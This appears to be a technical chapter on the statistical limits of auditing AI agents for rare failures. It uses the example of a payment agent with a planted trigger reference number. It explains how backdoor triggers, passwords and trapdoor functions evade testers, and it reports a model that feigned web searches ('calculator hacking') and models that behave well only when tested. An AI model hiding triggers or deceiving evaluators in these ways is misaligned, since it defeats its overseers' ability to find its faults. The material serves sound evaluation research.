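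They also calculated what a tester should expect after a period of perfect operation. If a tester starts with no information about the failure rate and sees no failure for a time t₀, the probability of a further time t without a failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. To have an even chance of 10^9 more, the tester must already have seen 10^9. A strong prior belief can replace much of this testing, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, a tester who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand has to believe in the million-hour median almost from the start.

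Butler and Finelli identified one exception, a system that rarely receives inputs but is quick to test. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. But they point out that someone must also check whether each answer is correct. This often takes longer than the run itself, and it is a problem for the payment agent.

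Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt was about whether the test environment was faithful and the judge of the results reliable. Littlewood and Strigini also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor needed a failure probability of 10^−7 per demand, while a later reactor design required 10^−9.

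Their 2011 article also distinguished evidence about a failure rate from evidence of perfection. Careful programming and formal proofs can support the claim that a program has no faults, but they don't show that its failure rate is below a particular positive number. If an engineer has good reason to be 99% sure that a program is perfect, the probability that it ever fails is at most 1%, however long it runs. A finite number of random tests cannot establish this without a prior, because a program that passes them all could still have a positive failure rate.

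Later authors still disagreed about how useful the statistics are. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category, even though another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

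### When test inputs differ from real ones

All these calculations assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs a model receives in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Srivastava derives lower bounds on an evaluator's error when the two environments differ.

Let ε be the probability that a test input is a trigger and δ the probability that an input in real use is one. Let L be the difference in expected loss between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A *passive* evaluator draws m random test inputs and estimates the expected loss in use. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them is a trigger. A safe model and a faulty one then give identical results, so the evaluator has to report the same estimate for both, although their true losses differ by δL. Srivastava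 proves that for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m.

If mε is at most 1/6, this bound is at least 5δL/24. Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs and half of real inputs, and that L is 1. After 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.11, so the evaluator's estimate of the failure rate can be off by about 11 percentage points on average. A simpler argument doubles the constant. The errors of any single estimate for the two models add up to at least δL, so they average at least δL/2.

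An *adaptive* evaluator can choose each input after seeing the earlier results. Srivastava counters this with a random trigger set, built from a hash function so that any input the evaluator chooses has probability ε of being a trigger. The probability of finding a trigger in m queries is then at most mε. The worst-case expected error is at least

(εL/4) · (1 − mε),

which is at least 7εL/32 if mε is at most 1/8. The error is small in absolute terms, because with a random trigger set, triggers are on average as rare in use as in testing. But an evaluator who ran no tests and reported no extra risk would be wrong by only about εL on average, so the tests can reduce the error by only a modest factor.

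The limit of mε also holds without a hash function. Suppose the trigger is a k-bit pattern, drawn at random from the 2^k possibilities. Until the evaluator finds it, every result is the same as the safe model's, so choosing each input based on earlier results is no better than choosing them all in advance. Each input matches only one pattern, so m inputs find the trigger with probability at most m/2^k, which equals mε because ε is 2^−k. For the payment agent, testing 131,072 different reference numbers finds the trigger with probability 1/8, however the auditor chooses them.

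A simple pattern also has a much shorter description than Srivastava's hash function, which is a polynomial with as many coefficients as the evaluator has queries. For 131,072 queries and 20-bit inputs, the coefficients take about 2.6 million bits, whereas the pattern takes 20 bits plus a small overhead. A model therefore needs very little extra complexity to hide a trigger from an adaptive evaluator.

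If triggers are rare in tests but common in use, the evaluator's chance of finding one stays the same, but the harm is much greater. This can happen by accident, as with the large customer whose invoices all carry the trigger number. But if the trigger is random and unrelated to the real inputs, δ equals ε on average. Whoever supplies the real inputs needs some information about the trigger to make δ reliably much larger than ε.

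Srivastava constructs such a case with a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Given any first part, someone with the key can find a second part that makes the model misbehave, so δ equals 1. An evaluator who doesn't have the key and cannot compute the function has to guess, and for n-bit parts each guess succeeds with probability 2^−n.

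A secret password has the same effect and needs no cryptographic assumption. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a request contains a certain 60-bit code, and an accomplice adds the code to every real request. A million tests with random codes would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding the right one. But in both cases, an auditor would see the failure by replaying a single real request. If only half of all real requests contained the code, replaying five of them would reveal the failure with 97% probability.

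### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried this approach on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then graded the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of responses showing each kind was the forecast for its rate after release.

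The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models: 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed after the fact. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were revised after the model's release but fixed before the rates in use were examined.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

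The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate, 11.0 per 100,000, would have been a better forecast.

A larger sample would not have fixed this error. At the observed rate, 200,000 replayed conversations would contain about 70 cases. The forecast corresponds to about three, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

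They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They calculated a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000, for the 700,000 conversations that GPT-5.4 had with users after its release. A misbehaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed that the audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. Adding the probabilities, as in the class formula, gives at most a 5% chance of missing any new kind above the threshold.

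Without these extra requirements, the 3/p rule would give a threshold of about one in 233,000 for the same sample. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The evidence that such audits detect new kinds of misbehaviour is limited to one fairly common example, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that a simulation would have revealed it before the release of GPT-5.1.

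Replay may also help with models that behave well only when they detect a test. Such a model misbehaves when its input looks like real use, which is rare in ordinary tests and common after deployment. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

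Models that use tools are harder to replay, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the auditor wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A separate model was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the original session, the code files and other aids, that rate fell to 11.6%.

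Outside auditors usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried substituting 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### Catastrophes below the detection threshold

These simulations would mostly miss rare catastrophes. OpenAI states that its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. A service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, an auditor would need about 30 million simulated conversations without a failure.

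Automated grading makes samples of that size more practical. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a person would have to judge about 3,000 flagged cases, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. But automated grading saves work only if the grader recognises the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning, and that future models may not do so. They also suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, which could reduce the number of runs.

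Even an unlimited supply of past conversations would not cover everything a new model might encounter. Williams and colleagues warn that old conversations may not exercise a new model's abilities enough to reveal the risks those abilities create. If the firm switched to 21-bit reference numbers when it released a new payment agent, half of the possible triggers would never appear on an old invoice, so replaying every invoice the firm had received would not test them.

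## Choosing which cases to judge

In random testing, the judge assesses every sampled case, including many whose outcome the auditor could have worked out from earlier answers. In *active learning*, the learner chooses which cases to have labelled. In the version that Hanneke and Yang analyse, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled inputs and requests labels one at a time, so each choice can depend on the earlier answers. Only the labels are counted, not the inputs. In a safety audit, the labels are the judge's verdicts, so the auditor can run the agent on as many inputs as they like and use the judge only for cases whose verdicts would rule out some possibilities.

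The simplest strategy, *disagreement-based* active learning, applies the consensus rule to the pool. The auditor draws inputs at random, skips those on which all surviving models agree, and has the rest judged. To miss nothing, the auditor has to continue until no disagreement remains. If an error rate of ε is acceptable, the auditor can stop once the disagreement region has probability below ε, because any surviving model matches the true one outside that region. As before, this guarantee requires realizability.

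### A threshold and an interval

Suppose a payment agent misdirects every payment whose reference number is at or above some unknown threshold. The auditor first judges the payment with the middle number. If the agent misdirects it, the threshold is in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it is in the upper half. Each judgement halves the range that could contain the threshold, so ten judgements locate it to within 1/1,024 of the full range, and 20 locate it to within about a millionth. This binary search takes about log₂(1/ε) judgements to locate the threshold to within a fraction ε of the range. A single judgement at the highest number would show whether the agent ever fails, but with the search the firm also learns which payments it can leave to the agent.

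Suppose instead that the agent fails on one unbroken block of at least 1,024 reference numbers, or 1/1,024 of the range, which could be anywhere. Judging every 1,024th number is sure to hit the block. Fewer judgements could miss it, as in the earlier example of 1,024 separate blocks. The auditor therefore needs 1/ε judgements, which take about 171 hours, compared with 100 minutes for the threshold. After the first failure, two binary searches find the ends of the block with at most 40 more judgements. Halving ε adds one judgement for the threshold but doubles the number needed to find the block.

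Wide blocks are much easier to find. An auditor who keeps halving the gaps between judged numbers would hit a block covering a tenth of the range within 15 judgements.

If the agent has no fault, a learner that guesses "always safe" is right before the first judgement, but the auditor can't know that until all 1,024 results come back clean. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey, reports a 2008 result by Balcan and colleagues that guaranteeing a predictor's accuracy, as an audit must, takes a different number of labels from producing an accurate predictor.

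### What the star number decides

Hanneke and Yang prove a general theorem that covers both examples. Let s be the star number of the class, d its VC dimension and |H| the number of models in it. The *label complexity* is the smallest number of labels with which some learner can reach an error rate of at most ε, with high probability, for every model in the class and every distribution of inputs. In the realizable case, and up to constant factors, it is at least

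max( min(s, 1/ε), d, ln(min(1/ε, |H|)) )

and at most

min( s, d/ε, s·d/ln s ) · ln(1/ε).

If the star number s is finite, the upper bound grows only as ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks. If s is infinite, the lower bound grows as 1/ε, which is no better than labelling a random sample. Thresholds have a star number of 2, but rectangles, linear separators and intervals of any width all have infinite star numbers. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes the classes with a finite star number as a relatively limited family.

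The payment class has a finite but large star number, s = 1,048,576. The lower bound is therefore about 1,000 judgements for an error rate ε of one in a thousand and about 100,000 for one in 100,000. It stops growing at about a million judgements, when ε falls below 1/s and the auditor has to check every number.

These figures apply to the worst distribution of inputs. If all reference numbers are equally likely, no agent in the class fails more than once in a million requests, so an auditor who accepts a failure rate of one in a thousand needs no judgements. In the worst distribution for that rate, almost all requests use about 1,000 reference numbers, any of which could be the trigger.

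Neither bound depends on how much confidence the auditor wants, within the range the theorem covers. Random testing, by contrast, needed about 50% more tests to go from 95% to 99% confidence. In the active setting, the learner has unlimited unlabelled inputs, so it can gain confidence by using more inputs instead of more labels.

The *disagreement coefficient* explains why the two kinds of class behave differently. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines it using the set of models that differ from a given model on at most a fraction r of inputs. The coefficient is the probability of the region where these models disagree, divided by r, maximized over all models and all r above a chosen minimum. On a uniform line, all thresholds within r of a given one disagree on a region of size 2r, so the ratio is 2. In the payment class, each faulty variant differs from the safe model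 on one number in 1,048,576, but together the variants disagree everywhere, so the ratio is 1,048,576. Both values equal the star number of their class. Hanneke and Yang prove that the largest disagreement coefficient over all distributions always equals the star number.

A low coefficient means the auditor needs few extra judgements as the pool grows. After m random inputs, the surviving thresholds lie in a gap that covers about 2/m of the line, so only about two of the next m inputs fall in that gap and need judging. Each doubling of the pool therefore takes about two judgements, and the 20 doublings needed to reach a million inputs take about 40. In the payment class, clean results barely shrink the disagreement region, so doubling the pool roughly doubles the number of judgements until numbers start to repeat.

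The theorem assumes that the learner picks from a pool of naturally occurring inputs. A learner that can construct its own inputs may do much better, and *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* notes that some classes with an infinite star number then need only logarithmically many labels. For example, suppose the payment agent had 20 diagnostic commands that nobody uses in practice, and a faulty variant mishandled a command exactly when the corresponding bit of its trigger was 1. Judging the 20 commands would reveal the trigger, and one more judgement at that number would confirm whether the agent fails there. But constructing inputs doesn't help without such a link between them, since Angluin's lower bound for finding a secret string holds even when the learner can ask about any string.

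### When the judge makes mistakes

Hanneke and Yang also analyse noisy labels, and the cost depends on where the errors fall. Suppose the judge has a probability of at most β of being wrong about any case, where β is below 1/2. Up to logarithmic factors, the upper bound becomes

min( s, (1 − 2β)d/ε ) / (1 − 2β)².

Dividing by (1 − 2β)² multiplies the number of samples required by about 1.6 if β is 10% and by 25 if β is 40%. Thresholds still require few samples compared with intervals.

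Errors are much more harmful if they can cluster on difficult cases, where the judge may do little better than tossing a coin. Suppose we know only that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ν of all cases. To come within ε of the best model's error rate with probability 1 − δ, a learner then needs at least about

(ν²/ε²) · (d + ln(1/δ)) + min(s, 1/ε)

labels, whatever the class. If ν is one in a thousand and ε is one in a million, ν²/ε² is a million. Locating a threshold this precisely took 20 judgements with a perfect judge and now takes on the order of a million. Once ν exceeds the square root of ε, all classes with the same VC dimension cost about the same, apart from logarithmic factors.

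In this model, asking about the same case again returns the same answer, so the learner cannot correct an error that way. Hanneke and Yang's algorithm instead divides the inputs into cells where the correct label rarely changes, and takes a majority vote among many inputs in the same cell. This works well for an average error rate, but it would label a single trigger harmless if the trigger shared a cell with a thousand harmless reference numbers. An auditor looking for isolated failures would need a second opinion on the same case from a judge who does not make the same mistakes.

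A judge can also raise false alarms. One who is wrong once in a thousand cases would report about 1,000 failures in a complete audit of a safe payment agent.

### When only clean results cost money

An investigation that uncovers fraud may pay for itself, but investigating an honest transaction wastes money and may annoy the customer. In *Auditing*, Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2013) study an extreme version, in which a judgement is free if it finds a failure and costs one unit if the case is clean. The *auditing complexity* is the number of clean cases the auditor has to judge.

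For thresholds, the auditor starts at the highest reference number and works down. Only clean results count toward the number of judgements, and the first one reveals the threshold, so the count is one. A binary search could return about 20 clean results. The method also works if the best threshold is wrong about at most k cases in the pool. The auditor then continues until k + 1 results are clean and chooses the threshold that best fits the answers.

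For rectangles, the cost depends on whether the failures are inside or outside the rectangle. Suppose each payment has two numerical features, such as the amount and the age of the invoice, and the agent works properly only when both are within certain limits, so the failures are outside. The auditor can scan each feature from both ends and stop each scan at the first clean result. This takes at most four paid judgements, or 2d with d features.

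If the failures are inside the rectangle instead, the auditor may have to pay for every case in the pool. A small enough rectangle can enclose any one case alone, so after each clean result, any remaining case could still be the only failure. Sabato and colleagues prove this even for rectangles with one corner fixed at the origin, by placing the cases along a quarter circle.

The table gives worst-case numbers of judgements for a pool of 1,048,576 cases with two features.

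| Where the agent fails | If every judgement costs money | If only clean results cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold | about 20 | 1 |
| Outside a rectangle | 1,048,576 | 4 |
| Inside a rectangle | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The savings in the last column come from not counting judgements that find a failure, so the judge may still have to examine many cases. If a threshold agent fails on half a million reference numbers, the downward scan includes half a million uncounted judgements. Leaving them out makes sense for a fraud team that recovers money from each failure, but an investigator still spends ten minutes on each case.

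The scan follows a general principle that the auditor should judge one case before another if a clean result on the first guarantees a clean result on the second. For a threshold agent, a clean result at the highest reference number guarantees a clean result everywhere. In the payment class, no result guarantees any other, so no order is better than another. For any finite class, Sabato and colleagues propose choosing the case whose clean result would eliminate the most models. This method's cost is at most ln(|H| − 1) + 1 times the lowest possible cost, or about 15 times for a class of 2^20 + 1 models. Finding the lowest-cost strategy exactly is NP-hard.

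Sabato and colleagues also give a general lower bound for noisy cases. It applies to any class with a VC dimension d above 1 and any learner that always comes within ε of the best model's error rate. For any value ν of that best rate, there is a distribution on which the learner needs at least about d·ν²/ε² clean results. If the best model is wrong about 1% of cases, coming within 0.1% takes on the order of 100d clean results, and coming within 0.01% takes 10,000d. Noise therefore still adds to the number of judgements needed, even when those that find failures aren't counted.

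Counting only false alarms reduces the total number of judgements very little when failures are rare, because almost every judgement is then a false alarm. In a complete audit of the payment class, it would exclude at most one judgement in 1,048,576. It helps much more once an auditor has found a large region of failures and wants to know how far it extends.

### Estimating an average property

Much of the theory of auditing concerns averages. Yan and Zhang consider a regulator who knows a company's model class and wants to estimate *demographic parity*, the difference between the rates at which a model gives a favourable decision to two groups. The regulator needs only the model's decisions, which queries reveal, so the audit requires runs but no judge. Random sampling estimates the difference to within ε with about 1/ε² queries for any model class.

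However, the estimate may be wrong if the company switches models after the audit. A *manipulation-proof* estimate is within ε for every surviving model, so it holds after any switch that leaves the audited answers unchanged.

Yan and Zhang give an example where this takes far more queries. One group has a single possible input, which the model always rejects. The other has n equally likely inputs, and the model may accept or reject each of them independently. A fixed number of random queries can estimate the difference between the groups' acceptance rates to within 1/4 with 90% confidence, however large n is, but a manipulation-proof estimate needs a number of queries proportional to n. If the regulator has seen n/2 rejections, the company could still accept all the other inputs and raise the second group's acceptance rate from 0 to 50%.

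The best deterministic strategy follows from a recursion. Let V be the set of surviving models, and let V[x, y] be those that give the answer y on input x. If the property varies by at most 2ε among the models in V, then Cost(V) = 0. Otherwise,

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]).

In the recursion, the auditor chooses each input and an adversary chooses the answer. Yan and Zhang note that the method can handle properties other than fairness. For the payment agents, where a judge supplies the answers, the number of cases to judge depends on whether the auditor wants to know the failure rate or whether the agent ever fails. If the property is the failure rate and ε is one in a million, the auditor doesn't need to judge any cases, because all the possible rates already lie between 0 and 1/1,048,576. If the property is 1 when the agent ever fails and 0 when it never does,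 and ε is below 1/2, the auditor needs to judge 1,048,576 cases, because the adversary keeps answering "safe".

For demographic parity, Yan and Zhang prove that the required sample size is at most proportional to ln |H|/ε². They find a sample on which every model's measured demographic parity is close to its true value. Such a sample exists because demographic parity is a difference between averages. The bound doesn't apply to whether a model ever fails, because that isn't an average.

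The bound can also be large for averages. If a class contains every labelling of n inputs, ln |H| is about 0.69n. Yan and Zhang also show that no efficient algorithm can approximate the optimal cost to within a factor of 0.3 ln |H|, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm that takes slightly more than polynomial time.

An auditor who doesn't know the model class can still estimate some averages. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, write a model as a weighted sum of parity functions, which depend on whether an even or odd number of selected input bits are 1. They estimate only the large weights. They need roughly 1/ε samples to estimate robustness, measured by how often a small change to an input changes the output, and roughly 1/ε² to estimate group fairness.

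The method would miss the payment agent's fault. Suppose all reference numbers are equally likely, and we write the agent's failures as a function that is −1 at the trigger and 1 elsewhere. Every weight except the constant term then has a size of 2^−19, or about one in 500,000, so an auditor who kept only the large weights would conclude that the agent is safe.

More informative answers can reduce the number of queries. *XAudit* considers an auditor who wants to know whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature, such as a postcode. Random testing takes about ln(1/δ)/ε pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. But one *counterfactual explanation*, which gives the nearest input on which the classifier's answer would change, is enough. The difference between the two inputs is parallel to the classifier's weight vector, so the auditor can see whether the feature's weight is zero.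 Similarly, a supplier could reveal the trigger by naming the nearest reference number that its agent would misdirect. However, the result assumes truthful explanations, and a supplier who planted the fault has a strong reason to lie.

### Capacity matters less for rare failures

When a class contains every possible labelling, no audit strategy protects against manipulation better than random sampling. Godinot and colleagues prove this by calculating how much demographic parity can still vary after the audit. The range is

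2 − (share of group 1 audited + share of group 2 audited).

Only the number of queries in each group matters. Auditing 10% of both groups leaves a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows nothing about the class is in the same position, because they cannot rule out any labelling.

With such a class, choosing inputs carefully doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed to check for rare failures either, and the consequences are more severe than for averages. Each query about an average narrows its possible range a little, so an auditor can stop when the range is small enough, but an auditor who has to rule out every failure must judge every input.

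Low capacity does not help in the same way. Godinot and colleagues also study *dictionary models*, which store labels for m inputs and answer 0 on all others. When m = 1 and the label 1 means a failure, these models form the payment class. If two groups of customers each have half of the reference numbers, demographic parity can vary by only about four in a million across the class before the first query. A fairness auditor could therefore approve the agent immediately, but ruling out a failure would still take 1,048,576 judgements.

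Linear models show the same contrast. They left very little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets in the experiments by Godinot and colleagues, but their star number is infinite. An auditor who knew only that an agent's failures lay on one side of some line might have to judge every case in a pool arranged on a circle.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (January 2026) considers companies that update their models after an audit. The auditor does not know the original model's class but does know the class from which the company will choose its replacement. A *weak* audit requires finding one model in the new class that preserves the fairness value as closely as possible, and a *strong* audit requires identifying all the models that preserve it. The paper proves that neither is possible if the new class has infinite VC dimension. It adds that practical models have a limited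 number of parameters and therefore a finite VC dimension.

An infinite VC dimension is also a problem for an auditor looking for rare failures. For any number k, a class with this property shatters some set of k inputs, so any one of them could be the only failure in the set. An auditor who could judge only those inputs would have to judge all k to rule out a failure.

A finite VC dimension limits the number of samples needed to audit average behaviour, but not the number needed to rule out every failure. A weak fairness audit needs a sample roughly proportional to the *SP dimension* divided by ε², and the SP dimension never exceeds the VC dimension. If reference numbers could be arbitrarily long, the single-exception agents would still have a VC dimension of 1, so a finite sample would be enough for the fairness audit. But no finite number of judgements that find no failure would show that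 the agent never fails.

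## Assumptions about where failures lie

Ruling out an isolated trigger takes many judgements because a clean result on one case gives no information about the others. An auditor who knows something about where failures occur may need fewer. Failures might affect whole groups of similar cases, or fall mostly among cases that someone already suspects. If somebody planted the fault, they may have had no control over which input triggers it. For each of these assumptions, there is a theorem showing that far fewer judgements are enough, but the assumption can be false without the auditor noticing.

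### Similar cases, similar dangers

Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that handles T inputs in a row and can ask its mentor about any of them. Each action has a *payoff*, which is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only by seeing what the mentor does when asked. Ideally, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor while asking about an ever smaller share of inputs.

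The agent can carry answers over from one input to another under an assumption called *local generalization*. Inputs are points in an n-dimensional space. For any inputs x and x′, let A be the payoff at x of the mentor's action for x, and let B be the payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′. The assumption is that

|A − B| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, then a similar spot of 3.1 mm is probably harmless too.

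Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalization alone is not enough. If an agent's number of questions grows more slowly than T, its worst-case chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero as T grows, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections and decides by coin toss which of two actions is right in each, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

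Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces a million random inputs but asks about only 100. At least 99% of the 10,000 sections then contain no question, so the agent has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. On average, one wrong action in 40,000 causes a catastrophe, so after about 500,000 wrong actions the agent has only about a four-in-a-million chance of having avoided one.

The mentor in this proof could be following any of 2^10,000 policies, one for each pattern of coin tosses. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a simpler class. In addition to local generalization, they require one of two conditions:

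- The class has a finite VC dimension d, and the inputs are *σ-smooth*, meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.
- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, in which case an adversary may choose every input.

Smoothness stops an adversary from aiming at a single point. If σ is 0.01, a region that covers a millionth of the space receives at most one input in 10,000 on average.

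### When the agent asks

The algorithm adds a rule for unfamiliar inputs to an ordinary learning method called Hedge. It starts with a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each policy a weight. For each input, the agent does the following:

1. With probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that predicted a different action.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that this policy proposes.
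3. It then checks a list of earlier unfamiliar inputs and the mentor's answers to them. If the mentor chose the proposed action for some input within a distance r, the agent takes that action. If not, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the list.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule caps the added risk from each at L · r. For a million inputs in one dimension, Plaut and colleagues' settings give p = 10% and r = 1/10,000. The number of mistakes is then on the order of 100 · (d/σ) · log T, and each adds at most L/10,000 to the probability of a catastrophe.

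They measure the agent's safety by subtracting the logarithm of its chance of avoiding catastrophe from that of the mentor. When this gap is small, it is roughly the extra probability of catastrophe. In a bounded input space, and with a mentor whose payoff never falls below some positive minimum, the gap shrinks at least as fast as

T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

and the share of inputs the agent asks about shrinks at least as fast as

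T^(−1/(4n+2)) · log T.

Both go to zero, but very slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. The table leaves out the logarithm and all constants, so it shows only how the guarantees depend on n and T.

| Dimensions n | Safety gap, T = 10^6 | Safety gap, T = 10^12 | Share asked, T = 10^6 | Share asked, T = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 25% | 6% |
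| 10 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 72% | 52% |

The algorithm is also slow, because it goes through every policy in its approximating set for each input. For a class of VC dimension 2 and a million inputs in one dimension, the theorem's upper bound on the size of that set is about 170 billion policies.

Plaut and colleagues give a second algorithm for inputs on a line, which needs neither smooth inputs nor a finite Littlestone dimension. It divides the line into g buckets per unit of length, asks one question in each bucket it uses, and splits a bucket in half once many inputs have fallen into it. Suppose the mentor's policy divides the line into at most K segments, with one action in each, and the mentor's payoff is always at least μ. The number of questions is then at most

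(range of the inputs + 4) · g,

and the safety gap is at most 4LKT/(g²μ). This covers thresholds, for which K is 2.

These bounds have no hidden constants. If L = 1, the mentor never causes a catastrophe, and there are a million inputs between 0 and 1, setting g to 31,623 limits the number of questions to about 158,000 and the chance of catastrophe to 0.8%. With 100 million inputs and g set to one million, the limits are 5 million questions, or 5% of the inputs, and a 0.08% chance of catastrophe.

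### Why an isolated trigger breaks the assumption

Suppose the payment agent's reference numbers are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The mentor holds the invoice at the trigger and pays all the others. Paying at the trigger is certain to cause a catastrophe, but paying about a millionth of a unit away is perfectly safe, so L must be at least about a million. With L this large, an answer about one number guarantees nothing about its neighbours, so the agent has to ask about every new number. If the inputs formed a continuous range and the trigger were a single point, no L would be large enough.

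With a moderate L, the assumption makes isolated triggers almost harmless. Suppose L is 1 and the mentor acts differently only within an interval that covers a thousandth of the line. Every point in that interval is within 1/2,000 of an edge, so an agent that ignored the interval would cause a catastrophe with probability at most 1/2,000 each time an input fell there.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that simple policies and uniformly random inputs are not enough without local generalization. In their example, the mentor acts differently in one of many equal sections, and any wrong action is fatal. The mentor's policy is an interval, so the class has VC dimension 2. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million inputs, and the agent asks at most 100 questions. About 100 inputs will fall in the special section, but the agent has at least a 99% chance of never asking about it. If the agent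 treats that section like the others, it fails. If it tries the special action in a section it has not asked about, it fails unless that section is the special one, out of at least 9,900 it has not asked about. They prove that the probability of a catastrophe is at least 98.8%.

Representing the inputs differently can sometimes make the assumption hold. Plaut and colleagues argue that if the danger jumps at 3 mm, a good representation would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The algorithm needs only the distances between inputs, not the representation itself. But an auditor who doesn't know the payment agent's trigger would have to place every reference number far from all the others. Giving each number its own dimension would do this, and L could then be less than 1. However, n would be 1,048,576, and the guaranteed share of questions would shrink only as T^(−1/4,194,306).

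In practice, the agent also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard methods for this measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested several methods on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which agents often learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved their performance. This is encouraging for changes that an agent can detect, but an agent would have no reason to ask for help with an invoice containing the trigger number, because it looks as familiar as any other invoice.

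### When a mistake changes what comes next

So far, the agent has only had to avoid catastrophes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect which states they reach next. Some of those states may be impossible to leave. Without help or other assumptions, no agent can be sure of doing well in such an environment. If one untried action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, the agent cannot tell which is which.

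The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would earn from the same starting state. An early irreversible mistake therefore counts against the agent at every later step. This is stricter than comparing the two in the states the agent reaches, since an agent stuck in a bad state could then look successful by doing as well as the mentor would from there.

The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives feedback at every step. It converts this into one that receives feedback only when it asks, and then makes it also ask about unfamiliar states. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe in any environment that meets the assumptions. The last part of the proof shows that any algorithm with this guarantee must also earn almost as much as the mentor. The guarantee must cover all these environments, because an agent could avoid catastrophe in one of them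 and still earn very little.

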